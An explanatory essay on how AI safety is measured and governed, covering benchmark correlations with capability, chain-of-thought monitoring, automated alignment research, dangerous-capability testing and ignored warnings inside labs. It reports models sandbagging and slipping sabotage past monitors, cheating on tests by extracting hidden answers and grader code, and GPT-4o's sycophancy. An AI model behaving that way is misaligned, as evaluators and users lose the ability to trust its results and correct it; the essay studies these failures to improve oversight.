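In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed judging safety research by measurement. They worried that a company could train a larger model and present its higher score on a "safety" benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

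To detect it, they first needed a single number for how capable each model was. They took 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that tests with widely spread scores would not dominate. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

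Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. When no models tie, this is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings give −100%.

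Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
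|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
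| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. Some of this pattern can be explained in hindsight. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, and a model that has learned more will know more about that too, whereas MACHIAVELLI tests what a model does. But Ren and colleagues warned against relying on such explanations without measuring the correlation, because equally plausible arguments had often been wrong.

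The formula used to measure a safety property can matter as much as the property chosen. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and always reports 60% confidence is as well calibrated as one that gets 90% right and always reports 90%. RMS calibration error, which compares stated confidence with actual accuracy, is zero for both. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, where lower is better. The second model scores better only because it is more accurate. This is why the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across chat models, and RMS calibration error only 20.1%.

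### What a correlation can and cannot show

A high correlation means a lab can probably raise the score just by training a bigger or better model. A property such as truthfulness still matters if it improves with capability, but a lab would get much of that improvement without a truthfulness team and could assign those researchers to something else.

Ren and colleagues were clear that a low correlation with capability does not make a safety benchmark good. A benchmark that gave out scores at random would also have a correlation near zero. Strongly negative correlations need care too. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge and then reverses the score, so its correlation with capability is about as strong as that of ETHICS, but negative. A lab can't use WMDP to pass off a bigger model as a safer one, but the score still mostly reflects how much the model knows.

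The correlation also doesn't show that capability causes safety. The companies with the best models may spend the most on safety training, which would make the two rise together. And a comparison across 26 models can't show whether a particular project worked. A team could make one model more truthful without changing anything else, even though TruthfulQA scores generally rise with capability across models.

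Comparing a model with itself before and after a change would deal with that last problem. Ren and colleagues accepted this but doubted that researchers would keep making such comparisons. Research on making image classifiers more robust had started with measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues therefore preferred benchmarks with the control built into the formula, such as RMS calibration error.

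### Results on newer models

Newer tests give different answers depending on which kind of safety they measure. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their tendency to avoid dangerous actions. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, found that more capable models were generally safer, although it excluded attempts in which the agent failed to carry out the task. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers human rights in people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 points lower.

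*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared general knowledge with several kinds of safety in the same set of up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more general knowledge did better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Knowledge had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). When the researchers extended the last two comparisons to about 40 models, the correlations moved to −0.16 and 0.34, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the change was real.

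They also found that small samples can mislead. Two of the safety benchmarks seemed to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Sample size matters for *Safetywashing* as well. A correlation above 80% across 26 models is unlikely to be luck, but one of around 30% could easily change with a different selection of models.

Some of the scoring rules reward incompetence. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and counts a failed attempt as safe. The safest of the 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, which had the second-lowest score on a graduate-level science test. It may have refused the tasks or been unable to finish them. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Answering "unsafe" every time earned a better headline score than five real models did.

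In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked models quite differently. One widely used measure of bias, BBQ-accuracy, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had found much the same for the BBQ questions whose text contains the answer. Two years later, BBQ-accuracy was often the only bias result that companies reported for a new commercial model. A lab that funded safety work based on its measured effect would therefore have to choose its measures carefully, and might be tempted to choose the ones it was already doing well on.

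### Why safety researchers need a say in training

Safety researchers also depend on capability engineers, who can damage the tools used in safety research. One important tool is the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. A monitor can raise an alert when a model writes that it plans to cheat, but only if training has not taught the model to leave such plans out. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from graders, even though it contains information that could help with training.

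Every team that trains the model has to respect this limit, and Anthropic accidentally broke it in some of its runs. A separate safety department that received the finished model might never find out that the limit had been broken, and could not easily restore what the training had removed. This is a strong reason to involve safety staff early, as Mark Chen wanted at OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary text, and stressed that these results came largely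 from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors.

OpenAI did not blame a particular training decision. Models may gain more control over their reasoning as they become more capable, in which case a rule about graders would slow the loss of chain-of-thought monitoring but not prevent it. The company called preserving this kind of monitoring "a core goal" of its research, but said it also needed ways to check alignment that do not rely on the chain of thought.

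The loss makes other good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, as OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest. But to the extent that the flags came from reading its reasoning, some of the drop could be because that reasoning reveals less.

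### When AI models do the safety research

Alignment researchers also increasingly depend on capable models as research assistants. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how far this can go in an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten failures to reduce, one at a time: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

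Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the result with the others. They could continue for up to 48 hours. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising a model from 40% to 70% scored 50%, or half of the gap to 100%. The score for several benchmarks was the geometric mean of their individual scores, which is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. Closing 90% of one gap and 10% of another gives 30% instead of 50%.

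For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The study also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the best automated method overtook the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

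The researchers cautioned that this was not a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the automated team could learn from each result. The automated team's best score came from roughly 150 attempts, and with that many, some will score well by luck. The people may also not have been the strongest in the field. A fairer test would give people the same computing power and two days to revise their ideas. Still, the automated researchers cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so a lab could afford to run many of them.

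In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The test covered only the same ten failures, so the gap in overall alignment could be larger.

These results make it harder to separate safety research from capability engineering. A lab can now argue that building a better model improves safety, because the model will do better safety research. But little in the procedure is specific to safety, so an engineer could replace the safety benchmarks with programming tests and use the same loop to make a model more capable. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, a tool that a safety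 team built to help alignment keep up with capability could instead leave it further behind.

Automated researchers also need someone to define success, and they had nothing to work towards for failures that nobody has yet turned into a benchmark. They were caught cheating in 39 of the study's 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported in the study came from those attempts. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might have got further.

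*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes a more worrying possibility, that honest automated researchers could repeatedly make the same mistake without people noticing. Much alignment work involves judgements that people find hard to check. A lab might go ahead with its next model because of a persuasive but mistaken argument, whereas it would know it had failed if it found no way to align the model. Faster research would then increase the need for people who try to prove its conclusions wrong, which is the job Anthropic assigned to alignment science in 2023.

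### Where a lab could draw the line

Safety research and capability engineering require many of the same skills, but they don't always produce the same results. Some people conclude from the overlap that the two are inseparable. They can point to RLHF, to the need for advanced models, and to elicitation, for which testers need many of the skills that capability engineers use. In Ren and colleagues' sample, however, sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a lab that relied on scaling alone would have had more of it. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them. Their data cannot establish why, but the companies' training choices are an obvious possible explanation.

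Sorting projects by purpose is practical because a manager knows the purpose when assigning staff and chips. However, anyone who wants resources has a reason to describe their project as safety research. Ren and colleagues observed that work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher tends to count as safety research by default. Other teams can also use a method developed for safety for other purposes, as happened with RLHF.

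Measured effects are harder to misrepresent, but a lab can measure them only after it has paid for the research. The measurements also leave out effects outside the model. RLHF might have passed a test that required safer answers with little change in capability, yet the main complaint about it was that ChatGPT attracted investment. Even the automated-researcher study rejected methods that made a model less capable but not those that made it more capable, and a lab would need to check for both.

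Labs would do better to judge a project by both its purpose and its effect. Before the project starts, the team could write down which failure it wants to reduce and whether it expects the model to become more capable. Afterwards, someone else could test the same model before and after the change and report any gain in capability alongside the gain in safety. This would not settle every case, but over a year the lab would see whether its safety budget was mostly paying for better products.

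It would also help a lab decide which safety research needs protection. Customers notice when a model invents facts, so a product team has its own reasons to pay for research on hallucination. Product teams have little reason to fund research on whether a model can hide sabotage from its monitors, because few customers will find out whether it can. That research should get priority for any computing power the lab reserves for safety.

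## Can the people who test a model be independent of the people who build it?

Testers can have their own manager and budget, but they still need the builders' help. A good test for a dangerous capability takes much of the same engineering as a good product, and it often needs models, software and information that only the developer has. Testers' scoring choices can also determine whether a model appears to cross a threshold, so it matters who makes those choices and who pays the testers.

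### Why a danger test takes engineering skill

A language model on its own only produces text, so to find out whether it can break into a computer, a tester has to connect it to one with software called a scaffold. The scaffold passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the results, and lets the model try again after a mistake. Building a good scaffold takes skill, and the choice of scaffold can change a score a great deal. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports testing OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on command-line tasks. The model solved 57.5% of them with a standard scaffold and 64.7% with the one OpenAI had built.

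More computing time can also raise scores. On the same tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at its lowest effort setting and 65.4% at its highest. Better prompts sometimes help much less. On a well-known programming test, telling Opus 4.6 to write its own tests first and use its tools more than 100 times raised its score only from 80.8% to 81.4%. Testers can't know in advance which changes will raise a score most, so they have to try many.

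Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. In its hacking tests, Anthropic counted a task as solved if any of 30 attempts worked. A model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in 30 independent attempts about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). That rule makes sense if a real attacker could keep trying undetected, but much less sense if one failed attempt would raise the alarm.

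### When 42 becomes 55

Suppose a lab will treat a model as dangerous if it can solve 50 of 100 hacking tasks. With a basic scaffold, the model solves 42. An engineer spends two weeks reading the failures and finds that the model kept losing its notes and gave up after one failed attack. She fixes both problems by changing only the scaffold, and the same model solves 55, so the lab would now treat it as dangerous.

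Both scores are uncertain because the 100 tasks are only a sample of the similar ones the lab could have written, and a different 100 would have given somewhat different scores. For a share p of n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. That interval is about 32 to 52 for 42 tasks out of 100 and about 45 to 65 for 55, so both ranges include 50.

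The lab's conclusion therefore depends on whether the builders must show that the model is below the threshold or the testers must show that it is above. A score of 42 isn't enough to show that the model is below, so a cautious lab could add safeguards. A score of 55 isn't enough to show that it is above, so a less cautious lab could carry on as before.

More tasks would narrow the ranges:

| Tasks | Elicitation | Share solved | 95% interval | Against a threshold of 50% |
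|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Basic | 42% | 32–52% | Probably below |
| 100 | Better | 55% | 45–65% | Probably above |
| 400 | Basic | 42% | 37–47% | Clearly below |
| 400 | Better | 55% | 50.1–59.9% | Only just clearly above |

The larger test with basic elicitation gives the most worrying result. The extra tasks have reduced the error due to chance but not the error due to a poor scaffold, so the lab is confident of the wrong answer, and a statistician could check the calculation and find nothing wrong.

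Showing that the engineer's work helped is easier, because the model attempted the same tasks before and after it. If the model solved 17 tasks that it had failed before and failed 4 that it had solved, the 95% interval for the improvement is about 4 to 22 percentage points.

Anthropic had real results like these with Opus 4.6. It asked the model to speed up low-level code, and estimated that an expert would need about 8 hours to make it 200 times faster and 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model's best result was 190 times with the standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. On 45 hard programming problems, it solved 21.24 on average, just under the threshold of 22.5. Averaging ten trials reduced the variation between runs, but a different set of 45 problems of similar difficulty could easily have changed the average by more than that gap.

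### What testers need from the builders

Testers need early versions of a model, and the builders control when testers get them. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 saved during training. Different versions scored highest in different areas of danger, so the company used the highest score from any version. A tester who had received only one version would have missed some of those scores.

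A late handover leaves less time for testing, which can change the results. In two trials, experts with PhD-level training used a model to help write a protocol for making a difficult virus. The first group had four days with Opus 4.5 and scored 0.61 on average, while the second had three days with its successor, Opus 4.6, and scored 0.52. The shorter trial may have made the newer model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic acknowledged that the conditions might explain some of the difference, but did not say why the second trial was shorter.

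Testers also need to know how the builders trained the model. Opus 4.6 scored 99.8% on a 2025 mathematics competition, and Anthropic was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in its training data. An outsider who can't search that data may be unable to tell whether the model solved the problems or recalled the answers.

Testers also need chips, sealed environments and working graders. A grader that rejects correct answers because of their format makes a model look weaker than it is, and Anthropic found faults of this kind in its own tests of autonomy. Testers may have to wait for chips if a training run needs them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work of all kinds.

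Finally, testers need a version of the model without safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 40 of the rest. The tester records 40, but someone who stole the model and removed its refusals might solve 50 or more with it. Anthropic therefore tests "helpful-only" versions, which haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. An outside tester usually can't make such a version of a closed model and has to ask the company for one.

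### How training towards a test spoils it

A test is useful because its tasks represent a wider skill. Suppose engineers train the model on 1,000 exercises in the same style as the 100 hacking tasks, and its score rises from 55 to 80. Part of the gain may be real hacking skill and part may be familiarity with the style of the exercises. If the lab chose its threshold of 50 by studying models without this training, a score of 50 no longer indicates the same level of skill. Training can also lower a danger score without making the model much safer, which is why Google DeepMind kept its assurance tests from developers.

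Engineers may train towards a test without intending to. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can grade, and testers like such tasks for the same reason. Pathways AI's *Glimpses of AI Progress* (2025), a newsletter essay, suggests, as a rule of thumb, that models are good at things people can build tests for. This is an observation, not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible. A well-made automated test needs little change to become a training environment, and a capability team that is short of environments will want to use it.

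Even choosing between versions of a model can distort a test result. Suppose ten versions would each solve 45 of the tasks on average, and luck gives each score a standard deviation of five points. The lowest of the ten scores will typically be about 37. If the builders release that version because it seems the safest, and report the same score as evidence of its safety, they make it look about eight points less capable than it is. Testing the chosen version again on new tasks would remove this error, but someone has to write those tasks and keep them away from the builders.

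### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also undermine a test by cheating. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To find a model's time horizon, METR uses software tasks with an estimate of how long each would take a skilled person. It then has the model attempt them and fits a curve, which in simplified form is:

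P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The hours are a person's working time, and the model may finish much faster.

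METR considers a model to be cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it.

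METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model took a shortcut. Doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. This may be too low, since the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting these attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, but that credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. The estimate was then 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work.

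METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The two estimates with intervals were very uncertain, and the highest was far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Changing one scoring rule shifted the estimate by more than a factor of 20. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

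If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received a summary with only one of these numbers, the model would look roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 at 11.3 hours, or far ahead of any earlier model at 270. A tester would have settled much of the question before the group met, perhaps by marking attempts as failed. The tester may also affect how often the model cheats, because METR thinks this depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

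METR did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or had reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so its independent judgement depended partly on the company's own measurements.

METR also took some reassurance from the cheating, because OpenAI had noticed and disclosed similar misbehaviour inside the company, which suggested that it would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide its misbehaviour. Telling whether a model has done this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

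### When a lab asks its own staff

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A score below 0.6 on a set of automated research tasks would have ruled this out for Opus 4.6, but the model scored 0.6124. It did too well on most of these tests for them to remain useful, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff.

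The survey asked whether the model, given better scaffolding and tools, could probably replace such a researcher within three months. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its summary, Anthropic reported that 0 of 16 believed the model could do this.

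Anthropic had good reasons to ask its staff. They see the model fail at real work that a fixed set of tasks may not capture, such as managing a vague project for a week. *When AI builds itself* also argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic surveyed more than just the heaviest users of Claude, because those users' work might be unusually easy to automate. But this meant including some people with less experience of what the model could do.

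METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised both the questions in the staff survey and the follow-up. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the risk at 2% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Staff could see from the title and introduction that the survey would help rule the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted, because of its own research on programmers, that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

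The selective follow-up is a problem even if nobody applied pressure. Some of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the threshold, but Anthropic did not report going back to them. METR rated this a minor issue and, from the summaries it saw, had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone. It also found that one of the other five had never directly answered the question, so "0 of 16" was inaccurate. METR (2026) objected to this in its original May review, then dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to make a correction.

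A sample of 16 is also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all of them had said no, up to 17% of its technical staff could have held the opposite view (the upper limit of a 95% interval).

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly because people had used Opus 4.6 for months with no credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The evidence from those months of use did not exist when Anthropic released the model in February.

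In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi complained that Anthropic had proceeded "on the basis of vibes" once the model passed its tests. He accepted that a model might barely pass and still lack the ability being tested, but pointed out that thresholds exist for a reason. Anthropic's best answer is its extra report on sabotage risk, which did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. When a lab can't rule out a danger, acting as though it is present makes it less important to determine whether it is.

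Anthropic also changed a threshold for biological weapons in the same system card. In the virus trial, it had previously treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model now has to help people more before it triggers the warning. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both thresholds, so the change didn't affect the conclusion, but it would have reversed it if the average had been three.

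### When a model helps to judge itself

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to test Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, staff had the model debug the testing software, analyse results and fix faults. The company admitted that a model with bad intentions could interfere with tests of its own abilities. It considered the risk small because it had found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals. That is reasonable, but the evidence about its goals also comes from tests, so the argument is partly circular.

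Ordinary mistakes are probably a more common danger than sabotage. Anthropic warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A change that makes a grader slightly too strict could lower every later score without anyone noticing. But Claude can read far more test records than people can. When Anthropic had it compare results across the autonomy tests, it found that Opus 4.6 had broken the rules of a coding task. People had caught the same fault in Opus 4.5 by reading the records themselves. A lab can get much of this benefit at lower risk by using a different model to check the records and having people reread a random sample.

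Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, relies on models even more. Anthropic had its own models read Slack messages and other internal records and rate how much of each kind of AI research work Claude was doing. The scale, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3 it collaborates under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

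Using models makes such a large review practical, and a lab could repeat it every month. But the line between collaborating and leading is a matter of judgement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work. By Anthropic's figures, about 64% of the work was at AL3. If the models had wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 items to AL4, the true share at AL4 would be about 19%. That would still be a very large increase since February, so this error would affect the level much more than the trend. The trend would be less reliable if Anthropic had changed the rating model between the two measurements, because a newer model might apply the scale differently.

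### Testing inside the team, in a separate team, or outside

| | Access | Skill | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers inside the training team | Nearly everything, immediately | Best at elicitation, but may know less about attackers | Hours or days | Low; they may be judging their own work |
| Separate internal team | Most things, on request | Can combine elicitation with specialist knowledge | Days or weeks | Depends on who sets their priorities and pay |
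| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Strong in its own field, less familiar with the developer's tools | Often weeks or months | Separate employer, but the developer may control access and publication |

A separate internal team looks like the best of these for routine testing, since it can test the latest version of a model and still report to someone without a launch date to meet. But it shares the company's assumptions and its financial interest in the model. The survey of 16 employees shows how easily this can matter. Its lowest possible answer was "below 50%", and it took an outsider to point this out, even though everyone involved may have been honest.

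Outside evaluators work on terms that the developer sets. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it had given some of them early versions of models, models with fewer protections and access to the models' written reasoning. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay them, but payment never depends on the results. METR said that OpenAI could legally have blocked its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on private information. METR did not change any conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight". Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's review of the staff survey, but did not.

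Outside evaluations can also come too late to inform the first release decision. METR began its official review of Anthropic's report a month after the release of Opus 4.6 and published the review two months later. It was faster with GPT-5.6 Sol, publishing its results on 26 June, the same day as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI was then starting a limited preview and planned a general release within weeks, which left some time to act on the findings.

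Deeper access can produce a much better assessment. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, describes a second METR project at Anthropic, in which researchers interviewed staff and studied company-supplied internal data over about 11 weeks. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for much of the change. It was less sure about messier work that is hard to grade. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times and that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier.

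On this evidence, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Outsiders can't fully check that view because Anthropic redacted much of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, but that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, but accepts access to models and free use of them. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access similar to its employees'.

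Some tests are too demanding for most outsiders to run. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make the model through further training. Few organisations outside the big labs have the computing power and expertise to test this, so OpenAI did the training itself and had outsiders review its methods over several weeks. OpenAI published which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

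A lab could divide its other tests in a similar way. Capability engineers would help with the scaffold, because they are good at getting a high score. Before they started, someone outside their team would set the rules for counting cheating, refusals and broken graders, and for deciding which survey respondents to contact again. The engineers could still argue that a rule was wrong, but only before they knew how it would affect the result.

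## Why have warnings inside labs failed to change decisions?

Some warnings never reached the people making the decision. Decision-makers heard others but gave them too little weight, and some came from staff who understood the danger but had no power to stop the work. Each kind of failure needs a different remedy, so it helps to ask in every case who saw the problem, whom they told, who could act, and what reason anyone gave for continuing.

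The sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy helps explain why warnings fail to change decisions. Structural secrecy is the way an organisation's ordinary divisions and procedures keep people from learning things, even when nobody is hiding anything. Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA managers disputed this, and the officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the argument.

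Normalisation of deviance occurs when a group comes to accept something it once treated as a warning. Hot gas had damaged the seals on space shuttle flights before the Challenger accident. Each time, engineers studied the damage and judged it tolerable, and the shuttle's safe return made the next case easier to accept. Vaughan concluded that those involved had mostly followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives. If she was right, replacing a reckless manager would not have prevented the accident.

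Information is lost through structural secrecy and discounted through normalisation of deviance. A separate problem is that the people who raise warnings may lack authority over the decision. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching Challenger, but their own managers reversed the recommendation.

### The rushed tests of GPT-4o

According to a July 2024 Washington Post article, *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o, its new flagship model, for catastrophic risks into one week that May. The Post reported that the company did this despite complaints from staff, because its leaders had already set a launch date. People who spoke to Fortune remembered the tests taking nine days. One employee told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied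 that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Both the testers and the people who could have moved the launch date knew there was too little time for testing. The main problem was therefore that the testers lacked authority. They could complain about the schedule, but they could not hold the launch until they were satisfied with their testing.

Their warning was about the testing, not anything they had found in the model. OpenAI later rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium, mainly because of how persuasive its writing was, and its framework at the time allowed release at that level. The launch did not cause the kind of catastrophe the tests were looking for. This doesn't show that a week of testing was enough, since a poorly tested model can still turn out to be safe. But a good outcome makes the next short test easier to defend. The reports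 in 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews further would fit that pattern, although automation may also have allowed it to do the same tests faster.

### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It praised users too readily and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

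The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before OpenAI released the new version of GPT-4o, the automated tests generally looked good. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

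OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few testers felt uneasy about it. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The people deciding knew about the testers' unease but discounted it and went ahead, on the grounds that users liked the model. However, the update had trained the model partly to win users' approval, so a trial that measured approval was a poor way to find out whether the model had become sycophantic. The automated tests did not look for sycophancy at all. The testers' discomfort, though vague, was therefore better evidence than it appeared to be.

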